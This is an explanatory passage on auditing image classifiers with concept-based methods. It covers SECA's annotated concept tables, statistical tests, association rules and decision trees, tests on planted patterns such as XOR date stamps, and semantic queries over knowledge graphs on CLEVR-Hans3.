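SECA has two other ways to analyse the table. One is to mine association rules, a technique that researchers developed for supermarket data to find patterns such as "customers who buy bread and butter also buy milk". The rule "stripe AND hood → ambulance" has three numbers attached, which can be read off the table above:

- Support is the share of all images that fit the whole rule, 51/300 = 0.17.
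- Confidence is the share of images with both concepts that are labelled "ambulance", 51/56 ≈ 0.91.
- Lift is the confidence divided by the overall share of ambulances, 0.91/0.50 ≈ 1.82. A lift of 1 means that the concepts make no difference.

Rules can combine any number of concepts. To avoid checking every combination, SECA uses the Apriori algorithm. A combination can't be more common than any of its parts, so if a concept falls below a minimum support, Apriori skips every combination that contains it. Soilis needed this minimum because any concept that occurs in only one class gets the highest possible lift, however rare it is. In a task with three kinds of aquatic animal, his top 20 rules all had the same lift. Setting the minimum support at 0.2 fixed this, but the same setting would exclude a pair like "light AND sky" that occurs in 2% of images.

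The other technique is a decision tree, which splits the images by the concept that best separates the labels, then splits each group by the concept that best separates it, and so on. Each path from top to bottom is a rule that combines concepts with AND and NOT. A tree needs more data than SECA usually has. The pedestrian table had 78 columns for 300 images, and Balayn and colleagues found that the tree was fitting chance patterns in the sample. They recommend trusting only its first few levels.

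### What SECA found

For the vehicle task, Balayn and colleagues took 3,000 photographs of ambulances and moving vans from ImageNet, a large public collection, and annotated 300. They examined a network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, then a version they had fine-tuned (trained further) on just the ambulance and moving van classes. Soilis used the Inception-V3 network for this task. Before fine-tuning, it labelled 77% of the validation photographs correctly.

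These are some of the concepts that Balayn and colleagues report, with their values of V:

| Before fine-tuning | V | After fine-tuning | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 0.50 | Light | 0.61 |
| Window AND stripe | 0.50 | Blue light | 0.53 |
| Stripe AND car side | 0.46 | Blue light AND grey car side | 0.45 |
| Stripe AND mirror | 0.44 | Cross | 0.39 |
| Stripe AND tyre | 0.44 | Light AND cross | 0.39 |
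| Orange stripe | 0.38 | Road | 0.32 |
| Stripe AND chassis | 0.28 | Chassis AND wheel | 0.28 |

Balayn and colleagues expected fine-tuning to make the network rely more on backgrounds. For vehicles, it mostly shifted the emphasis from the stripe to the flashing light, and the road is the only background concept in the list.

They also link two combinations with NOT to vans, both before fine-tuning. One is the absence of a stripe and, apparently, of a flashing light, with a V of 0.47. The other is a stripe without a light, with a V of 0.44. The first makes sense, but the second is hard to reconcile with the other results. If stripes without a light indicated vans at 0.44 while stripes in general indicated ambulances at 0.50, then with equal numbers of each label, stripes with a light would have to indicate ambulances at more than 0.7. "Stripe AND light" would then top the list, but nothing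 in the list scores above 0.50. Cramér's V has no sign, because chi-square squares the differences, so the direction has to come from the class frequencies. The most likely explanation is that a stripe without a light also indicated ambulances.

### Where the sky appears

Blue sky comes from the paper's opening illustration. Balayn and colleagues do not include it, alone or in a pair, among the concepts they report from SECA for vehicles before or after fine-tuning. Its absence is weak evidence that the network ignored the sky, because the published list skips some ranks, such as the second, seventh and eighth after fine-tuning. A sky concept could have scored above 0.2 and still be missing from the list. The annotators did come across highlighted skies, which appear in two of Soilis's four sample annotations of vans.

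Sky does turn up in the results of ACE, the method that groups similar image patches and gives each group a TCAV score. ACE doesn't name its groups, so Balayn and colleagues looked at ten patches from each and kept a concept if it was recognisable in at least five. When the patches were mixed, they joined the names with OR. After fine-tuning, one of the groups with a perfect score of 1 was "light-grey car side OR sky OR road". The OR is there because the people naming the group could not settle on one name for its patches, which were probably similar in colour, and not because the network follows an OR rule.

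Before fine-tuning, "white sky" had a TCAV score of 0.05 for the class "moving van", and "orange letters OR red letters" had a score of 0.01. Both groups are at the bottom of ACE's ranking, but they may still matter to the network's decisions. A score of 0.01 means that moving towards orange or red letters failed to raise the van score in 99% of the van images, as one would expect if the network had learned that such letters belong on ambulances.

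Soilis points out that ACE looks for whatever makes the network classify an image as an ambulance rather than one of 999 other things, whereas SECA looks for what separates ambulances from vans. For example, ACE gave "black" a perfect score for ambulances. Annotators had found something black in the highlighted areas of 83% of the ambulances, but also of 75% of the vans, so the V for "black" was only 0.09.

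### Does the pair matter, or only the stripe?

"Window AND stripe" is near the top of the list, which might suggest that the network combines the two concepts. This can be checked by comparing the pair's score with the scores for window and stripe alone. Balayn and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the argument here is based on the published scores and is not one of their findings. Only one of the four published analyses, all based on 300 annotated images, gives a score for window alone.

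| Analysis | Stripe | Window | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soilis, comparing tests, rules and trees | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Soilis, comparing two kinds of table | 0.51 | Not given | 0.49 |
| Soilis, comparing SECA's forerunner with ACE | 0.49 | Not given | 0.51 |
| Balayn and colleagues | 0.50 | Not given | 0.50 |

The pair scores about the same as the stripe alone, and which of the two scores higher changes from one analysis to the next. Balayn and colleagues estimate that a V based on 300 images is off by 0.026 on average, so differences this small mean little.

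A network that used only the stripe could produce these numbers. If the window is highlighted in most images with a stripe, the column for the pair is nearly a copy of the column for the stripe, and the two get similar scores whether or not the network uses the window. The side of the vehicle may likewise have contributed nothing in an example that Soilis uses to show the value of combinations. In that example, the side points to an ambulance when it appears with a stripe (0.40) and to a van when it appears with the underside (0.27), but the stripe alone scored 0.49 and the underside alone 0.30.

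After fine-tuning, "light AND cross" scored 0.39, the same as "cross" and well below "light" at 0.61. This is probably because nearly every image with a highlighted cross also had a highlighted light. If so, the table has too few crosses without lights to show whether the network needs the two together.

A tie between a pair and one of its parts doesn't rule out a combination either, because the test puts images with only a stripe, only a window, or neither into one group and compares that group with the images that have both. Here are two invented sets of counts for 300 images, 150 of them labelled "ambulance". Both give a V of 0.54 for the stripe, 0.37 for the window and 0.50 for the pair, the same as in Soilis's first analysis.

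| Highlighted concepts | Labelled "ambulance", first set | Labelled "ambulance", second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 of 78 (92.3%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Stripe only | 10 of 12 (83.3%) | 22 of 30 (73.3%) |
| Window only | 48 of 108 (44.4%) | 8 of 26 (30.8%) |
| Neither | 20 of 102 (19.6%) | 60 of 184 (32.6%) |
| Interaction | −0.16 | 0.29 |

In the first set, the window matters less when there is a stripe, whereas in the second it matters only when there is a stripe. Even all three scores together are not enough to distinguish these networks.

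Even if a pair of concepts has a clearly higher V than either concept alone, the two may not interact in the classifier's decisions. Suppose a classifier labels as "ambulance" half the images with only a light, half of those with only a blue sky, all of those with both and none of those with neither. The effects add up, so there is no interaction. With equal numbers of each kind of image, V would be 0.50 for the light, 0.50 for the sky and 0.58 for the pair.

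The rules and the tree offer a little more evidence about windows, because both can show what a concept adds once another is present. Balayn and colleagues report a mined rule that a white vehicle side, a black tyre and an orange stripe together indicate an ambulance. In Soilis's analysis, that rule had a lift of 1.73, but an orange stripe alone had 1.82, so the two extra conditions made the label "ambulance" slightly less likely. An orange stripe with a black window had a lift of 1.95, so images with both were labelled "ambulance" about 7% more often than images with an orange stripe in general. This small gain might only reflect the angle of the photographs. Soilis's decision tree split first on the stripe, and the window was not among its ten most important concepts, even though the window by itself had a V of 0.37. The simplest reading is that the network relied on the stripe and that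 windows tended to be highlighted along with it.

The four rates would give a much better answer and require no new annotation, because the original table already records each concept separately for every image. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) link the code on a companion page and offer the data on request.

### Association and the highlighted areas

Even the four rates would only describe an association, because nobody changed a photograph to see whether the label changed. A window and the side of a vehicle were highlighted together in 61% of Soilis's ambulance images and 31% of his van images. The table would look much the same whether the network uses that view as evidence or photographers take ambulances from the side more often and the network relies on the stripe visible from there.

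SECA is meant to reduce this problem by admitting only concepts that the saliency map highlights. A sky that appears in every ambulance photograph but never affects the label should be left out of the table. This depends on the map's accuracy, and highlighting is imprecise. Balayn and colleagues note that things can be included just because they are next to an important object.

The opposite error is worse for an auditor. If the map doesn't highlight the sky, annotators won't name it, and later analysis can't find a concept that isn't in the table. The tests on rows of numbers suggest that such misses are common, although SmoothGrad was not one of the 14 methods tested.

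A 0 in the table can therefore mean either that the picture has no sky or that the sky is there but not highlighted. So "Light AND NOT sky" means "a highlighted light and no highlighted sky", which includes ambulances photographed under a blue sky that the saliency map didn't highlight. SECA still has an advantage over single saliency maps, because by comparing many images it can find that a label is associated with the absence of a concept.

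### Replacing the annotators

In 2021, Balayn and colleagues judged that software could not do the annotation. They tried DeepLabv3, a program that divides a picture into regions and names each one. It marked an ambulance as a single region and labelled it a bus, missing the stripes and the flashing light. Soilis had the same problem and also noted that the program gave no colours or other attributes.

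Vision-language models, which process images and text together, have largely removed that obstacle. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, black out the parts of an image that matter little according to a saliency map. They give the rest to a vision-language model with the classifier's label, and the model describes what is visible and rates from 0 to 5 how well that fits the label. Nguyen and colleagues read 200 of these outputs and accepted 86% of those from GPT-4o-mini and 79% of those from Gemini-1.5-flash. When they instead overlaid the map on the image in colour, as SECA does for its annotators, the figures dropped to 76% and 54%. Both models are old as of late 2026, so current ones would probably do better.

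The result is a text and a rating for each image, not a table of concepts. Nguyen and colleagues summarise a dataset by counting how often the label was right and how often the visible area matched the label. These counts can show that a network often uses the wrong part of an image, but not whether it combines two concepts.

Other recent methods name concepts and measure how much they contribute. *CE-FAM* (2025) attaches a second branch to the classifier and trains it to imitate a vision-language model, so it can name concepts and find their regions without an annotated dataset. It measures each concept's contribution by its effect on the classification score, which is closer to a causal test than SECA's counting. *ConEx* (2026) also discovers and locates concepts automatically, and scores each one's contribution to a class. The auditor still couldn't tell from separate scores for the light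 and the sky whether the classifier combines them.

In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), a language model proposes concepts for each class, which for "cat" might include pointy ears and whiskers. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then finds each concept in the pictures. The classifier stays unchanged. This is fast, but an auditor is often looking for concepts that nobody would propose. For "ambulance", a language model would suggest a flashing light. It might also suggest the sky, since the method covers backgrounds, but it is less likely to suggest a watermark that one photographer put on all his pictures. SECA's annotators would name the watermark if the map highlighted it.

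*HiBug2* (2025) comes closest to an automatic version of SECA's table. It generates visual attributes for a dataset, tags the images with them, and searches for combinations that many misclassified images share. With CLIP as the classifier, it found about 500 such combinations. Such a search could find that an ambulance classifier fails on "flashing light AND night sky". Because it looks for errors, it would miss a bad combination that gives the right answer on the available photographs. *HiBug2* also warns that the number of combinations grows very quickly. Soilis's vehicle table had 103 objects and attributes, which make 5,253 pairs and 176,851 triples.

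The ambulance query would benefit mainly from the larger sample. If a model tagged all 3,000 vehicle photographs and 2% showed both a flashing light and a blue sky, the auditor would have 60 such images instead of 6, and the standard error of the interaction would fall from about 0.16 to 0.05. But tagging errors distort the results most for rare combinations. If the model wrongly reported a flashing light in 2% of the 540 images that show a blue sky but no flashing light, it would add about 11 false cases to the 60 real ones, and the combining classifier's measured ambulance rate for the pair would drop from 0.90 to 0.78. The auditor could avoid this by checking the 70 or so images that the model tagged with both concepts.

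## Planted combinations: did the mined rules find them?

Nobody knows which concepts the vehicle network used, so nobody can check whether SECA's list for it is correct. Balayn and colleagues therefore also trained networks on pictures in which they had planted a pattern, to see whether SECA would report it. In two of these datasets, the pattern combines two concepts, so they come closer than the vehicle task to testing a query like "flashing light AND blue sky".

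### Date stamps on pedestrians

The pictures come from PA-100K, a collection of 100,000 street surveillance photographs of pedestrians. Soilis kept 49,302 of them, cropped each one to the top part, which shows the head and upper body, and trained the Inception-V3 network to label the person as male or female. For the planted datasets, text was added to every photograph according to these rules:

| Dataset | Female images | Male images | What decides the label |
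|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Date | Date and time | Time |
| D2 | White date | Yellow date | Colour |
| D3 | Half: date only. Half: date, time and city name | Half: date and time. Half: date and city name | Time XOR city |
| D4 | Half: white date. Half: yellow date and time | Half: yellow date. Half: white date and time | Yellow XOR time |

In D1 and D2, a single concept is enough to predict the label. In D3, a picture is male if its stamp has a time or a city name, but not both. Half of the stamps for each sex have a time and half have a city name, so neither one alone helps predict the label. D4 works the same way with yellow text and the time.

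### What high accuracy proves

A planted pattern is useful for checking the mined rules only if the network learned it. Balayn and colleagues checked that accuracy on the training pictures was close to 100%, which they attribute to the pattern being easy to learn. This is weak evidence that the network learned the pattern, because a large network can also classify its training pictures correctly by memorising them.

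Soilis gives better evidence. On photographs not used in training, all four networks were at least 98.98% accurate, compared with 76.25% for the network trained without stamps. In D3, a network that didn't combine the time and the city name would have to rely on the pedestrian, and the unstamped network's lower accuracy shows how hard that is. Most of the extra 23 percentage points must therefore come from the combination.

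The accuracy doesn't show how the network recognises the combination. The network might not use the concepts "time" and "city name" at all. If a city name takes up about as much space as a time, a network could solve D3 from the length of the text, classifying short and long stamps as "female" and medium ones as "male". The network may also ignore the stamp in some pictures, for example when the pedestrian's hair makes the label obvious.

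### Why a perfect XOR scores only 0.58

Suppose an auditor annotates 200 images from D3, with 100 of each label and equal numbers of the four kinds of stamp. The network follows the planted rule perfectly, and the annotators record everything in the stamps. The column "city AND NOT time" then has these counts:

| | Male | Female | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City AND NOT time | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| All other stamps | 50 | 100 | 150 |

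If the column had nothing to do with the label, the counts would be 25 and 25 in the first row and 75 and 75 in the second. Every count is off by 25, so

χ² = 25²/25 + 25²/25 + 25²/75 + 25²/75 ≈ 66.7

and Cramér's V is √(66.7/200) = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. The other three kinds of stamp give the same value. More generally, if a combination occurs in a share *q* of the images and always with the same label, and the two labels are equally common, then

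V = √(q / (1 − q))

The score is well below 1 because each combination accounts for only half of the images with its label. A column for the whole rule, "(city AND NOT time) OR (time AND NOT city)", would score 1. An auditor can request such a column from SECA, but the automatic search builds only AND and NOT combinations. An auditor who relies on that search has to assemble the rule from several entries with middling scores.

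Soilis published the 0.42 score in the table, and Balayn and colleagues published the others. Where annotators recorded the hour and the minute separately, the table gives the higher score.

| Dataset | Combination | Planted label | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | No city, no time | Female | 0.50 |
| D3 | City and time | Female | 0.45 |
| D3 | City, no time | Male | 0.46 |
| D3 | Time, no city | Male | 0.42 |
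| D4 | Yellow, time | Female | 0.60 |
| D4 | White, time | Male | 0.53 |
| D4 | Yellow, no time | Male | Not listed |
| D4 | White, no time | Female | Not listed |

For D4, the scores are about what a perfect XOR should give. With 200 annotated images, the number Soilis used for each planted dataset, 0.60 corresponds to 53 images with the combination and 0.53 to 44. Random sampling easily explains these differences from 50. For D3, 0.45 corresponds to about 34 images, which is harder to explain by chance. The annotators probably failed to record some city names or times because the saliency map didn't highlight them.

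Balayn and colleagues say that SECA found all the planted patterns. That is fair for D3, where all four combinations appear. For D4, the published lists contain only indirect evidence of the yellow dates without a time ("yellow day AND yellow year" at 0.37) and none of the white dates without a time, so the reader would have to work out the last part of the rule by elimination.

Even the indirect sign is odd, because "yellow day AND yellow year" should score 0. Every stamp has a day and a year, and yellow stamps are equally common in both classes. "City AND day" should also score 0 in D3, but Soilis reports 0.45, probably because the table records only what the map highlighted. If the map highlighted the time on stamps that had one and the day on stamps that didn't, "city AND day" would in effect mean "city AND NOT time".

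### How did the search find D3?

SECA's automatic search, as Balayn and colleagues describe it, pairs only concepts that pass a test on their own, so it should fail on D3. The time and the city name both have an expected V of 0, so each would pass only by chance, about one time in 20, and the search would usually not build "city AND time". This explanation is an inference from the two publications' descriptions of the method, since neither discusses the problem.

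D4 is easy to explain because SECA's table already has a "yellow hour" column, like the "orange-stripe" column in the vehicle task. The two planted concepts belong to the same object, so the search doesn't have to pair them. The ambulance query is more like D3 because a flashing light and a blue sky are separate things.

For D3, the most likely explanation is that the first version of the search had no filter. Soilis describes an option that puts all single concepts and pairs into one table and tests every column, and he used it for D3. His scores for "city AND NOT hour" and "city AND hour" match those in the later paper. That paper also lists pairs with two NOTs, which are missing from his results, so at least part of the analysis was redone or extended.

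Uneven highlighting may also have let the single concepts through. With 200 images, a V of about 0.14 is enough to pass. Soilis's full list for D3 doesn't include the city or the time alone, but it includes only scores above 0.2. D3 therefore shows that a table of annotations can contain an XOR and that testing every pair can find it, but not that the filtered search would.

A direct query for "city AND NOT time" avoids the problem, but the auditor has to already suspect that combination, as the people who planted it did.

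Association rules also avoid the filter. The Apriori algorithm would keep the combinations in D3, since each makes up a quarter of the images. The rule "city AND time → female" would have a confidence of 1 and a lift of 2, the highest possible with equal classes. A decision tree is less suitable, because neither planted concept gives it a useful first split. Soilis reports that tests, rules and trees all found the pattern in all four datasets, but shows the three sets of results side by side only for D2, where colour alone decides the label.

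### Partners that add nothing

The mined rules can also include concepts that aren't part of the planted rule. In D1, only the time decides the label, and "hour" and "minute" each scored 0.93. But Soilis also lists "minute AND shirt" at 0.70, "hour AND shirt" at 0.69 and "minute AND hair" at 0.42. "Minute AND shirt" scores well because "minute" does, and because the map often highlighted a shirt in the same picture. The same thing may have happened with "window AND stripe" in the vehicle task, but the correct rule for that task isn't known. Without knowing the planted rule in D1, someone might have concluded that the network combined the time with clothing.

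One weak concept can also fill much of the list. In D3, "shirt" scored 0.21, and so did eight combinations such as "shirt AND NOT jacket" and "shirt AND NOT neck". In each, the second concept was highlighted so rarely that excluding it did not change the score.

Balayn and colleagues say that possibly irrelevant concepts always scored below 0.2. Their example is "coat" in D3, at 0.19, which they say was highlighted because it was next to the text. But in the thesis, "shirt" has a V of 0.62 in D2, higher than any score for the combinations in D3. The network may have used shirts to some extent, since people's clothes offer clues to the label. More likely, the map highlighted the stamp in one class and spread to the shirt in the other. Either way, a cut-off of 0.2 would not have removed "shirt".

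D1 also tests whether SECA can detect an absence. Soilis found that in the female images, the map often missed the date and instead seemed to highlight the place where male images had the time. The network had apparently learned to check for a time. Soilis credits the NOT operator with revealing this, because "NOT hour" had a V of 0.93. But "hour" must have the same score, because swapping the ones and zeros in a column doesn't change V. NOT adds information only inside a combination, such as "city AND NOT time".

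### Men from the front, women from behind

Printed text is an artificial test, so Balayn and colleagues also planted a pattern by selecting photographs. In dataset D5, they compared a network trained on the original pedestrian images with one trained only on men seen from the front and women seen from behind. The second network should learn to distinguish faces from the backs of heads.

SECA's results changed as expected. With the original images, long and short hair scored highest, while hair in general was not significant. With the selected images, Soilis reports a V of 0.71 for hair, linked to women, and 0.61 for the neck and 0.48 for the cheek, both linked to men. Balayn and colleagues add that combinations such as "hair AND NOT nose" were more strongly associated with women than hair alone. This makes sense, because men seen from the front also have visible hair, and hair without a nose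 describes the back of a head well.

The ground truth about how the network decides is less certain here. The viewing angle determines every label, but the network was only 90.46% accurate on unseen photographs, so in some pictures it must have missed the angle or relied on something else. The result also doesn't show that the network combines hair with the absence of a nose. The table would look the same if the network recognised the back of a head as a single shape.

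### Three thousand pairs

Without planted patterns, an auditor has to search many combinations. The pedestrian table had 78 concepts, which form 78 × 77 / 2 = 3,003 pairs and 76,076 triples. If the auditor tested every combination at the usual 5% level and none had anything to do with the label, about 150 pairs and 3,800 triples would still pass.

With SECA's cut-off of 0.2, only one or two of the pairs would pass by chance, but about 40 of the triples would.

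The decision tree has the same problem, because it chooses the best of 78 concepts at every split. Balayn and colleagues describe a branch for pictures with no long hair, ear, background, black or road, which labels 25 of the 300 images "male" with 96% accuracy. In a similar tree, Soilis found that changing the last condition from "no road" to "road" gave "female", and suggested that a road might be an unusual sign of a woman. Only four images met the changed conditions. The tree split first on long hair, and no later concept had even a quarter of that concept's importance. Soilis left out columns such as "black hair" because they would have raised the number of columns from 78 to 273.

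Data mining researchers have long worked on this problem. The *tutorial on statistically sound pattern discovery* (2019), by Hämäläinen and Webb, covers statistical techniques for overcoming the shortcomings of standard pattern mining. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 300 images and 3,003 pairs, a pair would need a V of about 0.25 to pass, up from 0.11. A triple would need about 0.29.

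This is a fairly small drawback of testing thousands of combinations. With the 200 images of the planted datasets, the threshold for pairs would be about 0.30, and all four combinations in D3 would pass easily. SECA could therefore test every pair and keep false alarms rare, without using a filter that hides an XOR.

A strict threshold excludes rare combinations. By the formula above, a pair that occurs in 6 of 300 images can't score more than 0.14 when the two labels are equally common, even if the classifier labels all six "ambulance". It must occur in at least 12 images to reach 0.2 and at least 18 to reach 0.25. If only 2% of the photographs show a flashing light under a blue sky, the auditor has to ask about the pair directly or collect more pictures of it.

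### How many images, and who should annotate them?

To find out how many images are enough, Balayn and colleagues annotated 800 for each task. They ran SECA on 400 of them to get a reference list, then on smaller samples from the rest, and repeated this ten times. Recall is the share of the reference list that a sample recovers, and precision is the share of the sample's results that are in the reference list.

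With 100 images, SECA recovered the concepts with a V of 0.4 or more. For concepts with a V above 0.2, recall was at least 0.9 with 200 images and close to 1 with 300. Precision in the fish task fell slightly, from 0.93 with 200 images to 0.90 with 300, because larger samples make more weak concepts significant. Soilis gives lower figures, about 0.7 for pedestrians and 0.8 for the other tasks. In both, most of the errors involve concepts with a V below 0.2.

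These figures measure whether SECA gives consistent answers, not whether those answers are correct. If the map highlighted a shirt by mistake in every sample, that would count as a success. All the tasks had only two or three classes, and Soilis expects that more classes would require many more images.

Annotating 300 images took Soilis and his colleague three to five hours, and the resulting table can be used for any number of queries about the concepts in it. Soilis estimates that a single TCAV query for one class takes about two hours of computing, plus up to an hour per concept to collect example pictures.

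Balayn and colleagues also tried paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. Three workers annotated each set of ten images, which took them 28 minutes on average. For the fish task, the workers' results were compared with those from the authors' own annotations at three levels of detail:

| Detail of the authors' annotations | Precision | Recall | Average error in V |
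|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, such as "tomato" | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Medium, such as "food" | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Coarse, such as "background" | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At the finest level, more than half of the workers' concepts had no match in the list written by Balayn and colleagues, who attribute this more to the comparison than to the workers. The list used "shellfish" and "sauce" where workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid", and the matching program often failed to connect these words. The workers found the main planted backgrounds, such as water for sharks and plates for lobsters, and missed only a few small things, such as lemons. The perfect recall at the coarse level supports this explanation. The error in V rises at that level because the researchers merged only their own concepts, so a broad concept was compared with one of its parts.

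Different words for the same thing are still a problem for an auditor because they split one concept across several columns and lower its score. OR can rejoin the columns. In the fish task, separate parts of the shark each had a V of about 0.65 or less, but together they reached 0.83, above the 0.74 for the background.

Missed concepts are harder to repair, especially in combinations. If annotators record a light in 80% of the pictures that show one, and independently record the sky in 80% of the pictures that show it, they record both in only 64% of the pictures that show both. In an XOR, a missed concept also puts the picture in the wrong group. If a worker overlooks the time on a D3 stamp that also has a city name, the picture moves from "city AND time", where every label is "female", to "city AND NOT time", where every label should be "male".

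## Coloured shapes: explanations as queries to a knowledge graph

Without joint columns such as "orange-stripe", SECA's table wouldn't record which colour belongs to which thing, so a photograph of a blue light under a grey sky and one of a grey light under a blue sky would have identical rows. Researchers call this the binding problem. A knowledge graph avoids it by keeping a separate record for each object.

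### Graphs, queries and ontologies

A knowledge graph is a collection of short statements about individual things. For a picture of a large grey cube and a small red sphere, the graph would include the statements that the picture contains object 1 and object 2, that object 1 is large, grey and a cube, and that object 2 is small, red and a sphere.

A conjunctive query is a list of conditions joined by AND, with letters standing for unknown things:

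contains(x, y), Large(y), Grey(y), Cube(y)

This query returns every picture x that contains an object y that is a large grey cube. Because the same y appears in all the conditions, a single object must meet all of them. A query for a large object and a grey object that need not be the same would use y for one and z for the other.

An ontology adds background facts about the terms, such as "every cube is an object" or "every ambulance is a vehicle". A query for vehicles then also returns photographs whose descriptions mention only an ambulance. *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, by Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues, gives the example of a program that listens to coughs and advises three of five patients to see a doctor. All three have a sore throat and either shortness of breath, a dry cough or a loose cough. A fourth patient has only a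 sore throat and a fifth only shortness of breath. No query that uses just these terms returns exactly the three patients. Once the ontology adds that coughs and shortness of breath are all lung findings, the query "sore throat AND lung finding" returns exactly those three.

### Three scenes with the same table row

Suppose an invented classifier answers "class 1" whenever a scene contains a large grey cube.

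| Scene | Objects | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Large grey cube, small red sphere | Class 1 |
| B | Large red cube, small grey sphere | Other |
| C | Small grey cube, large red sphere | Other |
| D | Large grey cube, small blue cylinder | Class 1 |

In a flat table, scenes A, B and C have identical rows, with a 1 for large, small, grey, red, cube and sphere, so no combination of these columns with AND, OR and NOT can separate A from the other two. The column "large AND grey AND cube" is 1 for all four scenes, so it has no association with the answer. An auditor would conclude that the combination doesn't matter, even though it is all the classifier uses.

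The graph query gives the right answer. Only A and D contain a single object that meets all three conditions. The cube in B is large but red, and the cube in C is grey but small.

A "large-grey-cube" column would fix the table, but the auditor would have to know to add it. If objects come in two sizes, eight colours, two materials and three shapes, and a description can leave any of these unspecified, there are 3 × 9 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 323 possible columns and 52,003 pairs of columns. Relations such as "a light on the roof" would require even more columns.

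### Working backwards from the answers

Liartis and colleagues use such graphs to explain a classifier without looking inside it. They run it on a set of images described in a graph, collect the ones it puts in a class, and search for a query that returns those images and no others. Finding a query from its results is called query reverse engineering.

Every query corresponds to a rule. The query for a large grey cube becomes "if the image contains a large grey cube, the classifier answers class 1". Let A be the set of images that the query returns and P the set that the classifier puts in the class. Liartis and colleagues call a rule correct if no described image breaks it, and their theorem states that

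the rule is correct if and only if A ⊆ P

so a computer can check a rule by running one query. A correct rule might still cover only one image, so they also use three scores:

- precision = |A ∩ P| / |A|
- recall = |A ∩ P| / |P|
- degree = |A ∩ P| / |A ∪ P|

A precision of 1 means that the classifier chose the class for every image that met the query's conditions, and a recall of 1 means that it chose the class only for such images. *Semantic Queries Explaining Opaque Machine Learning Classifiers* (2021), an earlier paper by the same group, calls these two kinds of query under-explanations and over-explanations. They resemble sufficient and necessary conditions, but only for the images at hand, because nobody has tested the classifier on images with something removed.

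The search starts with one query for each image in P, listing everything the graph records about that image. The algorithm then repeatedly takes the two most similar queries and replaces them with one that keeps only what they share. Each merged query is a candidate explanation, so 125 images yield 124 candidates. Early candidates are usually precise but cover few images, and later ones are more general.

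To merge scenes A and D, the algorithm pairs every object in one with every object in the other and keeps the shared properties:

| | D: large grey cube | D: small blue cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| **A: large grey cube** | Large, grey, cube | Nothing |
| **A: small red sphere** | Nothing | Small |

The merged query is "a large grey cube and a small object", which returns exactly A and D. The algorithm keeps "a small object" because A and D both contain one, even though this condition excludes no scenes, since all four contain a small object.

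This thoroughness also gives the method its guarantee. If any query returns exactly the images in P, the final merged query does too. Otherwise, the final query still covers all of P, and no other query that does so returns fewer wrong images. The guarantee covers only queries built with AND. It also requires that all the consequences of the ontology fit into the graph as a finite list of statements, and that every merge keeps everything the two queries share.

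The computation can become enormous because pairing multiplies the number of variables. With n images and up to m variables in each starting query, the final query can have mⁿ variables. For 125 images with four variables each, one for the picture and three for its objects, this number has 76 digits. Liartis and colleagues therefore trim each merged query, deleting a variable if another one already meets all its conditions. When this is not enough, they either discard queries above a size limit or match each object with at most one object in the other query, but both shortcuts give up the guarantee.

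### A grey cube planted in training

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduced CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset that suits this method well. It consists of computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes in three classes, two of which have a planted property.

| Class | True rule | Planted in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is grey |
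| 2 | A small metal cube and a small sphere | The small sphere is metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | Nothing |

Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. The planted properties hold in all training and validation images. In the test images, the large cube has a random colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber.

Stammer and colleagues trained a convolutional network that reached 99.55% accuracy on the validation images but only 70.34% on the test images, so it had clearly learned a pattern that did not hold in the test images. Grad-CAM saliency maps did not reveal the pattern. Training the network to highlight the right objects raised its test accuracy only to 70.77%. Even a perfect map couldn't single out a cube's colour, because the same pixels also carry its shape, size and material.

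### What the queries recovered

Liartis and colleagues trained the same kind of network and ran it on the 2,250 test images, using the object descriptions that come with the dataset. It gave these answers:

| True class | Labelled 1 | Labelled 2 | Labelled 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 511 | 121 |
| 2 | 5 | 736 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 748 |

For each class, the next table shows the query with the highest degree and the one with the highest recall.

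| Class | Query | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large grey cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 1 | Large cube | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Metal cube, small metal object | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Cube | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Small yellow sphere, large blue sphere | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Large object, sphere | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The first query reveals the planted colour. To check it, Liartis and colleagues removed one condition at a time. Without "grey", the query also returned 547 images that the network had put in other classes. Without the large metal object, it returned 93 images, 10 more than the original query, and all were labelled class 1. The metal object was therefore another unnecessary condition. It may not have been a third object, since two variables in a query can refer to the same object, and a metal cube would satisfy both conditions.

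The published counts allow a stronger comparison. A large grey cube and a large cylinder appear together only in class 1, so the 93 images all belong to that class. The network therefore recognised all 93 class 1 test images with a large grey cube, but only 25 (about 4%) of the other 657 in that class. The cube's colour was random in the test set, so the two groups should otherwise be similar, and the difference is good evidence that the colour itself changed the network's answers.

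It is harder to tell whether the network would assign class 1 to an image with the grey cube but no large cylinder. A precision of 0.09 for "large cube" implies that roughly 1,400 test images contain one, about 650 of them from classes 2 and 3. If the large cube is grey in one in eight of those 650, about 80 images show a large grey cube without a large cylinder, and the network labelled at most seven of them class 1. So the grey cube was rarely enough for a class 1 label, but these images also contain the objects that define another class, which may have determined the label. A fair test would use scenes with a grey cube, no large cylinder and no other class's objects. The test set has no such scenes, because every scene in it belongs to one of the three classes.

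Liartis and colleagues conclude from the query "large cube" that the network paid more attention to cubes than to cylinders. That conclusion depends on at most seven images. Of the 125 images labelled class 1, 118 really belong to it and so contain a large cylinder. The query omits the cylinder only because at least one of the other seven images lacks it.

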